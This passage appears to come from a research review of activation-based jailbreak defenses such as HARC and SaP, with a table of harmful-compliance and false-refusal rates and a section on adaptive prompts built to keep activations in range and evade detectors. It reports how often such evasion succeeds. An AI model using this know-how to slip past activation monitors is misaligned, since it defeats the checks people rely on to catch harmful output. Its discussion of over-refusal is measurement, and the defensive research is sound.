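| Model | Harmful compliance | CodeAttack only | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
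| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 63.0 |
| HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 71.7 |

HARC made both models much safer and reduced refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. Some of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come from its extra term, which preserves predictions on harmless prompts. Even so, the results suggest that strengthening two directions can restore much of a model's refusal without making it refuse unusual requests in general.

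*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) gives further evidence that training on activations works through direction. The average change that this training made to Qwen3-8B's activations could be used as a steering direction. Adding it to the original model's activations caused few false refusals at moderate strength, but the false refusal rate reached about 21% at the highest strength tested.

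### Inputs built to stay in range

An attacker who knows which activations a safeguard monitors can search for harmful prompts that keep those activations normal. The paper on manifold trajectories tested four earlier detectors against such prompts, with thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the evasive prompts in Llama 2 7B and about 0% in Vicuna-7B. SaP caught none in either model, although 62% of the prompts built to evade it got a harmful answer from Llama 2 and 92% got one from Vicuna.

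Refusal can therefore fail while activations stay inside the region that a trained detector classifies as safe. Gao and colleagues' maps show the same pattern, with successful attacks leaving the region of refused requests. But SaP monitors only one layer, and the activations could have been unusual in other layers.

The detector that follows all the layers did better against prompts built to evade it, catching 76% in Llama 2 and 85% in Vicuna. By the paper's estimate, 17% of attempts on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna would both evade the detector and get a harmful answer. This estimate multiplies the evasion rate by the success rate, which assumes that the two are independent. The attacker had to use an approximation of the detector because its ranks don't change smoothly with the prompt. A better approximation might evade it more often.

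Staying in range made the attack less successful. In one series of tests on Llama 2, giving evasion more weight eventually reduced detection from 80% to 29%, but the share of prompts that got a harmful answer also fell, from 62% to 21%. We would expect this trade-off if the region hypothesis were true, but we would also expect it in any search with two goals, because more weight on evasion leaves less on getting an answer.

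*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports testing an activation-changing safeguard against an attacker who knew the steering vectors and their strengths. The method, which resembles AlphaSteer but works on models that accept images, still reduced harmful output. Llorente-Saguer's detector and HARC have not been tested against an attacker who knows how they work, and Lu and colleagues tested capping on an existing set of persona prompts.

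CodeAttack comes closest to such a test for HARC, though it wasn't designed to target HARC. The model's activations on CodeAttack prompts were close to those on harmless prompts before training and stayed there afterward, so the training had almost no harm signal to strengthen. Harmful compliance fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding preference training to HARC lowered it to 6%, but refusals of harmless CoCoNot prompts rose from 8.1% to 19.5%.
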